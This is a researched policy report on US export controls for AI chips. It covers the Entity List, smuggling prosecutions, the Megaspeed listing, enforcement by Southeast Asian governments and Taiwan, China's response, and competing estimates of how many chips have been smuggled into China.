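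An Entity List designation applies to every seller at once. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury can add a company by majority vote. The committee needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Commerce chairs the committee and BIS publishes the rule, so Commerce has a good deal of control over when a company is listed.

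Commerce added no one to the list between October 2025 and late November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The government had held off adding the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to the same article. Investigations continued during those 13 months, but the government didn't use one of its fastest ways to act on them.

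### The main prosecutions

In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said they had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. Only some of the defendants have admitted wrongdoing or gone to trial. In early December, EconoTimes reviewed five cases involving 14 defendants and found guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

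Operation Gatekeeper produced what the US attorney in Houston called the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips over about seven months. Chinese sources sent them more than $50 million to fund the scheme.

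Much less than $160 million worth of chips reached China. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth got there, according to Covering Katy News, and KEDT reports that the authorities stopped roughly $100 million more.

Two other men face charges over the same operation, and Hsu's plea does not establish their guilt. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of obtaining chips through buyers who posed as the real customers, and of running the relabelling at the warehouses. They accuse Benlin Yuan, who headed the US subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, of helping organise inspections of the mislabelled chips and of telling inspectors not to mention China.

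In the Florida case, prosecutors charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen in November 2025. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four alleged exports through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two allegedly delivered 400 A100 chips to China. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten supercomputers containing H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips. Ho and Li allegedly used Janford Realtor as the buyer, while Raymond supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama.

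The largest case concerns servers from a US manufacturer that press reports identify as Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. They allegedly had a Southeast Asian company order the servers as if for itself and then send them to China in unmarked boxes.

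According to the indictment, the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all the company's purchases, though press reports often give it as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors gave a value for the diverted servers only for the weeks from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. The total for the whole scheme could be much higher.

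Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts of conspiracy, including one to obstruct justice, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* in The Indian Express. His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, so he could testify against Liaw, who denies the charges. *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* in Tom's Hardware gave Liaw's trial date as 2 November 2026, but EconoTimes now reports that he is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro and allege that the defendants deceived its compliance staff.

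Lui was arrested on 1 October 2026, two years or more after most of the shipments in his case. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling servers worth over $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore, mainly in 2023 and 2024. His company, Earthmade Computer, allegedly received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping businesses. NDTV Profit reports that prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail because he might flee.

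The dates in the table show when each status was reported or took effect.

| Defendants | What the case covers | Known status |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million in chips exported or intended for export | Convicted on guilty pleas, October 2025; sentencing scheduled for February 2026 |
| Gong and Yuan | Alleged relabelling and false statements about destinations | In custody and facing charges, December 2025 |
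| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | 400 chips allegedly exported; two further shipments stopped | Facing charges, November 2025 |
| Sun | $2.5 billion in orders, at least $510 million diverted | Convicted on a guilty plea, autumn 2026; sentencing due 8 September 2027 |
| Liaw | The same alleged scheme | Pleaded not guilty; due in court 3 May 2027 |
| Chang | The same alleged scheme | At large in Taiwan, December 2026 |
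| Lui | Over $300 million in servers allegedly sent to China | Facing charges, October 2026 |

In several of these cases, the chips allegedly went through countries for which exporters needed no licence. BIS's November 2026 rule now requires a licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered companies that meet its reporting requirements. An exporter who wants to send chips to a front company in Malaysia must therefore either ship without a licence or make false statements to BIS to get one. Prosecutors can prove either of these more easily than what a seller knew about a buyer's later plans.

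### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites Bloomberg's count that the company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. US authorities suspect that some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. The Justice Department had not announced any charges against the company by early December 2026.

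The investigation took more than two years to produce a public restriction:

- 2024: BIS opens an investigation after its own monitoring reveals suspicious activity.
- May 2025: Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect the company and interview its chief executive. The Justice Department later takes over the criminal investigation.
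- October 2025: Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, asks Commerce to investigate Megaspeed, apparently unaware that it already is.
- 15 November 2026: Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, writes to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the delay.
- 17 November 2026: The two departments publish a joint statement on the investigation.
- 23 November 2026: Commerce adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List.

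Cantwell argued that Commerce had delayed restricting Megaspeed despite repeated national security warnings and had left Chinese companies free to rent advanced chips abroad, according to MeriTalk. The departments replied that Commerce had started the investigation, pointed to the site inspection and their other smuggling prosecutions, and promised to "bring the full extent of the law against Megaspeed" for any crimes.

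That answers a charge that they did nothing, but it doesn't explain why 17 months passed between the inspection and the Entity List addition. Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but "Commerce has the pen", according to the conservative website RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). After the listing, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said the department still had to explain the delay to Congress, and Cantwell called for a broader investigation.

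Investigators sometimes have good reason to delay a public listing, because it can alert a suspect, who may then destroy records or move goods. But Megaspeed had known of the investigation since June 2025, when agents arrived at its offices and questioned its chief executive, so secrecy can't have been much of a reason to wait after that. Prosecutors might still have asked Commerce to wait for another reason, such as protecting a witness, but neither department has said so.

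Nvidia's "no sell" list was a poor substitute for the Entity List. It was a private decision that Nvidia could reverse, and it placed no legal duty on other companies that sell servers with Nvidia chips. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban, and he has asked whether the ban covered the company's subsidiaries. Bloomberg's count includes the five months after the ban, but it doesn't show how much of the $4.6 billion arrived in those months.

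House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia influenced the case. In August 2025 the company contacted Commerce investigators directly to ask for a meeting, and reportedly told them that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had authorised the contact. BIS says it conducts enforcement "strictly by the book", and Nvidia says it regularly consults officials about the rules. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* notes that no congressional inquiry has established improper influence.

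McGuire also doubts that adding Megaspeed to the Entity List will have much effect. BIS attaches a note called Footnote 4 to some companies' listings, which brings more foreign-made products under US law. Commerce left the note off Megaspeed's listing, and McGuire argues that the listing therefore barely restricts Nvidia chips from Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already applies worldwide. The listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence.

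Tom's Hardware has the better argument about the most powerful chips. The omission matters mainly for less powerful foreign-made chips that no other US rule covers.

Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the six other companies, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to a Megaspeed affiliate. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will challenge the listing, according to bdnews24's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Because Commerce can list a company without a trial, a mistaken listing can do serious harm before anyone has tested the evidence.

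### Whether the penalties deter

The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the maximum for a large chip sale is twice its value. BIS can also deny a company all access to US exports, which can be far worse than a fine. When it did this to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. The Trump administration lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and replace its leadership.

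Most cases end in a settlement. In 2025 Cadence agreed to pay BIS $95 million and to plead guilty to a crime over sales of chip-design technology to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. That fine was twice the value of the equipment, the most BIS could impose, but less than one percent of the company's annual revenue. Neither case was about AI chips, and both concerned sales from several years earlier.

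Whether such a fine deters a company depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company would make a 20 percent profit on an illegal $100 million sale, and BIS would fine it twice the sale's value if it found out. The company would gain $20 million and risk a $200 million fine, so the sale would be profitable on average if the chance of detection were below 10 percent. A fine of four times the sale's value would lower that break-even point to 5 percent.

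Peters suggested at the February hearing that penalties could start at four times the value of the transaction or be "dramatically higher". He also warned against discouraging companies from reporting themselves. A company that finds an old violation may not report it if the penalty would be too high. BIS could reduce this risk by keeping large penalty discounts for companies that do report.

Higher fines would mostly affect established companies with money and a reputation to lose. They would make little difference to a company like Hao Global, which the US attorney described as having almost no assets. Seizures and criminal sentences matter more in such cases, because the owner could lose the chips and go to prison. Actual sentences can be far shorter than the 20-year maximum. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a California court sentenced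 a man to one year and one day in June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips to China. Someone like Chang, who remains in Taiwan, may avoid a US trial.

The departments have also cited an 18-fold increase in penalties compared with the Biden administration as a sign of tougher enforcement, but they haven't published the figures behind it. If the claim refers to total penalties, it is hard to reconcile with known cases. BIS fined one company, the disk-drive maker Seagate, $300 million in 2023, and 18 times that would be $5.4 billion. The $278 million from fiscal 2025 and the Applied Materials settlement together come to about a tenth of that amount. The departments may have compared average penalties or counted only certain kinds of cases.

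Another proposal would give the government ten years instead of five to bring an export control case. Congress made the same change for sanctions violations in 2024. A longer period would help with investigations like the one into Megaspeed, in which the records and witnesses are abroad, and smugglers could no longer escape prosecution by hiding a scheme for five years. But it would also make it easier for investigators to delay, and a penalty imposed in 2035 would come after most of the useful life of chips that reached China in 2025.

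## What other governments do about chip shipments

Many of the chips allegedly smuggled to China passed through Southeast Asia, where US agents can't search a warehouse or arrest a broker. They depend on the local government, which may have no law against sending the chips to China.

### Where US authority stops

A BIS officer abroad can ask to see a shipment and question the buyer. If the buyer refuses, BIS can deny later licences or put the company on the Entity List, but only the local police can enter the premises by force.

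In June 2025, BIS carried out a check at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation. The same day, Singaporean police, who had been investigating the company themselves since February, interviewed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed director, and took her passport. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026), they concluded a year later that they could not show she had committed an offence over the company's server declarations. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role and returned her passport, and she left Singapore the same day.

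The United States may be unable to extradite a suspect it has charged. Extradition treaties generally cover only conduct that both countries treat as a crime, and breaking a US export rule often isn't a crime elsewhere. Many countries base their export controls on lists agreed with other countries, but the United States set its AI chip limits on its own. In February 2025, a minister told Singapore's parliament that the country had no legal obligation to enforce such unilateral controls but expected companies to take them into account, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows the multilateral lists.

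Governments in the region also have reasons not to enforce export controls for the United States. Thailand's investment board began working with customs in 2026 to stop chips from passing through to China, but it said neutrality between the United States and China was essential, according to The Nation's *Thailand Crackdown*.

### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore has prosecuted people for fraud, rather than for breaking US export law, over servers that probably contained controlled chips. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the home affairs minister said US suppliers had sold the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. He did not know whether they had gone further, but said anyone in Singapore who had lied about the destination had committed an offence under Singapore law, with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

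The main defendants ran a group of companies called Aperia. Prosecutors say that Alan Wei, its former chief executive, and two colleagues told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly made false statements to Super Micro on behalf of another company. The suppliers are therefore the alleged victims. Prosecutors have to show that the defendants deceived them, which may not require proving that any server reached China.

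In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts of acquiring the proceeds of crime. Two companies linked to him allegedly bought 917 servers, worth more than US$100 million in total, from Aperia between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* (2026). These sales could help prove the original fraud, since a company that resold the servers was not their end user.

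The case now covers five people and six companies and was still pending in November 2026. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting every charge, and their lawyers want the court to consider the "regulatory flux" at the time, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million), which Wei allegedly bought partly with criminal proceeds.

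Singapore Customs took part in the raids that began the case, but border checks could not have caught most of the trade billed through Singapore. Nvidia billed about 22 percent of its revenue to customers there, while deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 percent, because many multinational companies pay their bills from a Singapore office. Prosecutors can use fraud law against false statements made in such an office even when customs officers never see the goods.

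### Malaysia's permits and planned disclosure law

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance US-origin AI chips or ship them through the country. Companies must also give the authorities 30 days' notice before moving items that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025). Someone who secretly sends an Nvidia server from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai may now break Malaysian law as well as US law.

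The permit rule doesn't cover chips that stay in Malaysia, even if a Chinese company rents them. On 12 November 2026, reporters asked the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. He said that if it bought chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law" would apply. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he had no plans for an investigation. But six days later, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported that Malaysia was investigating the unit.

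Johari also said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), the country's Digital Ministry was reviewing whether existing laws could be used against this practice. The review is surprising because the permit rule had taken effect 16 months earlier. Perhaps the re-exports took place before the rule, or officials doubt that it is strong enough to support a prosecution.

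Malaysia's government now wants data centres to disclose who operates them, how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. The requirement will cover only chips subject to US controls, and the government expects to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027. For now it knows little about who uses the chips. In late November the trade ministry still had no details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Operators had never been required to report that information, and those that only rent out space and power may not know who uses the machines.

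Comparing chip imports with electricity use could expose a data centre that declares thousands of chips but draws almost no power. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that this comparison can't provide an accurate count. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000 watts, so a seven-megawatt draw could come from 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, and chips often run below their rating. If 300 out of 10,000 chips went missing, the electricity figures would probably not reveal it. Inspectors would have to check serial numbers on site, and Johari didn't say whether the law would provide for that.

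### Taiwan, and countries that control chipmaking equipment

Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic technology, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted organisations. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung brought Taiwan's first known case over smuggled AI chips, indicting a group that allegedly bought 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for customers in China. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*, a Bloomberg report, lists nine defendants, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists eight.

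Prosecutors say 74 of the servers went to China, some through Indonesia and Japan. Taiwanese authorities seized the other 56 before they could leave. The servers were supposedly for a Taiwanese company that had not rented enough data-centre space to hold them. According to the indictment, the Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee hid this from colleagues during a site visit, and the manager then told Nvidia executives that the inspection was complete. If that is true, the sellers' check failed because people inside both companies helped the buyer. Prosecutors have not accused either company of wrongdoing.

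Prosecutors want a five-year sentence for the Nvidia manager for forgery and breach of trust. As in Singapore, the false paperwork may be easier to punish than the shipment to China.

Japan and the Netherlands have focused more on restricting the machines that make chips. In 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for some advanced lithography machines sold by the Dutch company ASML. These controls make it harder for China to produce its own AI chips, but they don't stop anyone from reselling an Nvidia server.

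Japan, South Korea and the European Union base their controls on international lists that include very powerful computers but measure performance in the high-precision arithmetic used for scientific simulation. AI mostly uses lower precision. Nvidia's B300 is far better suited to AI than the older H100 but much slower at high-precision arithmetic, so a server full of B300s can fall below a limit meant for supercomputers. These countries can also stop unlisted goods, but only if officials have a reason to suspect a military use.

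The defendants in the Taiwanese case allegedly set up a company in Japan as a transit point. Ordinary Japanese buyers need no US licence, so stricter US rules for Southeast Asia could make Japan a more attractive route.

### What cooperation has achieved

The seizure in Taiwan is the clearest success, because it kept 56 servers from reaching China. Singapore has let BIS inspect a suspect company and has brought serious charges of its own. But neither country's case had led to a publicly known conviction by early December 2026, and governments have been poor at sharing evidence.

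BIS had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, but Singapore says it learned of this only from the site check. For their own investigation, Singapore's police needed records from the United States to find out whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone elsewhere. The home affairs ministry says Super Micro gave "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 had produced little.

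Super Micro disputes this, saying it has answered every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. The US agencies may also have had good reasons to hold back, such as protecting their own criminal case, as Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, acknowledged in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Still, Singapore could not complete its investigation without records from abroad. Malaysia has a similar complaint. Johari said he had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and would need to see shipping manifests before he could act.

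The US licence requirement of November 2026 for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil gave those governments a reason to help enforce the controls. BIS will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well the country coordinates with it on enforcement when reviewing applications, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the Commerce Department also threatened to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations.

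Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand all responded by trying to protect their supply of chips:

- **Singapore** offered to help US officials check how companies there use their chips, but repeated that it doesn't enforce other countries' controls. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that Singapore could manage a loss of transit trade and cared more about chips for local users. Teo and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, then agreed to work out arrangements for those users.
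- **Malaysia** told its data centres to comply and asked Washington to clarify the licensing terms. Johari said the rule would give investors "clear direction".
- **Thailand** promised to scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and to act against any that re-export them. Its vice minister for commerce said she would have to talk to the United States "to make sure that the chips are coming".

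In late November Nvidia reportedly told server makers to stop deliveries to the four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply (The Thaiger, *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*, 2026). The threat of losing chips may persuade governments to inspect more sites and share more records. But a pause also hurts lawful buyers, and governments may cooperate less if their companies still can't get chips.

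### China's response

China rejects the controls altogether. Its foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* in the state-run Global Times. The commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries, and threatened countermeasures. The timing was awkward for both sides because President Xi Jinping was about to host President Trump in Shenzhen. The two countries' trade truce was also due to expire in January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

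Beijing had made a similar objection in May 2025, when BIS said that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. BIS soon softened this to a warning about the risks of using the chips. China's commerce ministry replied that the guidance was still discriminatory and that the United States was interfering even in how Chinese companies used Chinese chips, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025).

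The complaint has some merit, since the US rules cover goods that never enter the United States. But China has claimed similar powers. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese export licence. It suspended the rule the following month.

China has also discouraged its companies from buying chips that the United States allows them to have. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a "backdoor" or "kill switch", and the regulator published no evidence of either. The regulator's concern had some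 basis, because members of Congress had proposed mandatory location checks, but those proposals were for future chips and don't show that the H20 already had such a function.

Over the following months, according to press reports, Chinese officials asked companies to justify H20 orders, told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, and barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres. Customs officers reportedly stepped up inspections of Nvidia chips at major ports in autumn 2025 and told shipping agents in January 2026 that H200s were not permitted. Beijing published few of these instructions, so it is hard to tell how strict they were or how long they lasted. They are consistent with how few H200s reached China after the US approvals.

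Tighter Chinese customs checks could also stop some smuggled chips, but Beijing wants to protect its own chipmakers and has no interest in enforcing US law.

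## How many chips have been smuggled into China

Nobody knows how many controlled AI chips smugglers have taken into China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, estimates that they had smuggled in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Much of that estimate is an allowance for smuggling that no court, official or journalist has found.

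### Why no count exists

Chip companies often don't know who ends up with their products. They sell through server makers, distributors and resellers, and US law gives them little reason to check more than it requires, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). BIS can't easily find out for itself, because Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit its investigations inside China. Grunewald and Fist proposed that owners report to BIS, with serial numbers, whenever they move or sell more than 100 controlled servers or boards abroad within three months.

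Researchers rely on indirect evidence to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China, because they cannot look inside Chinese data centres. When tracing smuggled chips in Russia, researchers could examine weapons that Ukrainian soldiers had recovered.

Sales by country are the easiest figures to find but among the least useful. Grunewald and Fist point out that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than local AI companies could plausibly need. But most of those chips were only billed there, so we can't infer much about smuggling from the figure.

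Customs records are more informative because both countries should record the same trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the gap could have innocent causes, such as ordinary servers that Malaysia recorded as going to another port first.

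Very little of this trade can be tracked chip by chip. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for shipments that explicitly mentioned restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 such shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips in roughly the six months to January 2026. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

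Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't visit.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for individual chips. The sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 individual chips. If every seller had that much, the total would be:

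57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

However, the listings are poor evidence of the market's size, though they are good evidence that it exists. Most gave no stock figure, some were probably fake, and several sellers could have been advertising the same chips. Some older A100s on sale in China may also have arrived legally before the controls.

### The CNAS estimate for 2024

In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China that year (CNAS, 2023). In their 2025 paper, they estimated that about 140,000 had reached China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

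The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each unknown from an assumed range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the total that half the results exceed, and the 90 percent range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent.

The simulation covers two kinds of smuggling. In the first, small sellers buy chips through shell companies abroad. Grunewald and Fist assume there were 38 to 150 such sellers, each moving 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40 to 99 percent of them to China. Grunewald and Fist assume only a 20 percent chance that the second kind happened at scale in 2024, alongside the first.

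Sales per seller are the main source of uncertainty. The highest assumed figure is almost 60 times the lowest, while the highest number of sellers is only four times the lowest. The press reports behind the estimate suggest that sellers average about 200 chips a year. At that rate, 70 sellers would sell 14,000 chips a year, compared with 840,000 at the top of the assumed range.

The median of 140,000 therefore depends on some sellers being much bigger than the average in those reports. Journalists found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, which gives this some support. But Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that they focused on how large-scale smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated how hard it is.

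### How Epoch AI reached its figure

Epoch estimates the total number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China. To add up different models, it converts them into H100-equivalents based on how fast they process 8-bit numbers. An A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100, and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, as about 2.3.

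The first estimate starts with a list of alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two unresolved cases account for most of the total: Super Micro servers make up about half, and Megaspeed's missing chips nearly 40 percent.

Epoch then reduces the total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case went to China, and that Megaspeed diverted anywhere from none to all of its missing chips. It also assumes that reports are about 80 percent accurate overall. Taking the middle of each range leaves roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents.

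Finally, Epoch accounts for undetected smuggling by assuming that investigators and journalists have found about 25 percent of the total, a rate influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 150,000 by 0.25 gives 600,000, close to the median of 530,000 from Epoch's full simulation.

The assumed detection rate accounts for nearly all of the range in this half of the study, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's main text puts the rate at 10 to 80 percent, although a note on the same page gives 10 to 60 percent. The same 150,000 would imply a total of about 190,000 at a rate of 80 percent, or 1.5 million at 10 percent. There is no direct evidence of the rate for chips.

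Epoch's second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, largely using the CNAS ranges. It allows for much higher sales per seller between April and July 2025, when the United States had blocked the H20 and the Financial Times reported that smuggled chips worth more than $1 billion reached China. It then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers obtain outside the resale market. This gives a median of 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Sales per seller are again the main uncertainty.

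Epoch's final figure is a weighted average of the two estimates, calculated within the simulation. Epoch acknowledges that averaging raises the median and narrows the range. The combined range starts at 290,000, higher than the start of either separate range. Averaging is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but the estimates rely on several of the same press-reported cases and could both be wrong in the same direction. Someone unsure which estimate to trust would do better to use the full span of both, from about 180,000 to 2.3 million.

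ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same H100-equivalent unit. The table compares the three estimates, with 90 percent ranges in brackets, as Epoch reports them.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
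| Total to end of 2025 | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates are fairly close, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS method. Epoch's total for 2025 is higher partly because Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells.

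Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power at Epoch AI's low estimate and more than half at its high estimate. Even at the high estimate, they would make up only about 7 percent of the world total. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch judged that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come much closer to the largest US cloud companies. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

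Smuggling may have changed since 2025. Epoch notes that investigators have broken up several large operations and that the United States has loosened its export rules, though few legally exported chips have reached China.

### A check against court records

The total in court records is much smaller. Prosecutors say Greg Lui bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit. That is about $35,200 per chip if each server held the usual eight.

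Three US cases have clear dollar figures: $160 million for Hao Global, at least $510 million for the Super Micro servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025, and $300 million for Lui. At the price per chip in the Lui case, the combined $970 million would buy about 27,600 chips. That is under a tenth of Epoch's low figure if each chip counts as one H100.

Using a different price per chip changes the estimate modestly. In another case, the Justice Department says a defendant ordered 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, for about $170 million in October 2023. At eight chips per server, that is about $28,300 per chip. At that price, $970 million would buy about 34,200 chips.

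The chip model matters more, because many of the Super Micro servers allegedly contained B200s. Epoch converts the $2.5 billion in that case to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, so $510 million would be about 29,000. The Hao Global figure is too high because it includes attempted exports, and Epoch counts only 1,776 chips that reached China. With both changes, the three cases total about 39,000 H100-equivalents, or 13 percent of Epoch's low figure.

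The result also depends on how much of the $2.5 billion to count, since the indictment says only that most of the servers went to China. If half did, the three cases would total about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 28 percent of Epoch's low figure.

So court records can't confirm even the low end of Epoch's range, but they also don't show that the range is too high, because they cover only schemes that US prosecutors have found and chosen to charge. Some of those charges are unproven. Prosecutors announced the Lui case in October 2026, six months after Epoch published its estimate, although most of the alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024. At Lui's price, his case adds about 8,500 chips that weren't on Epoch's list. This supports Epoch's view that its list was incomplete, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many chips it missed.

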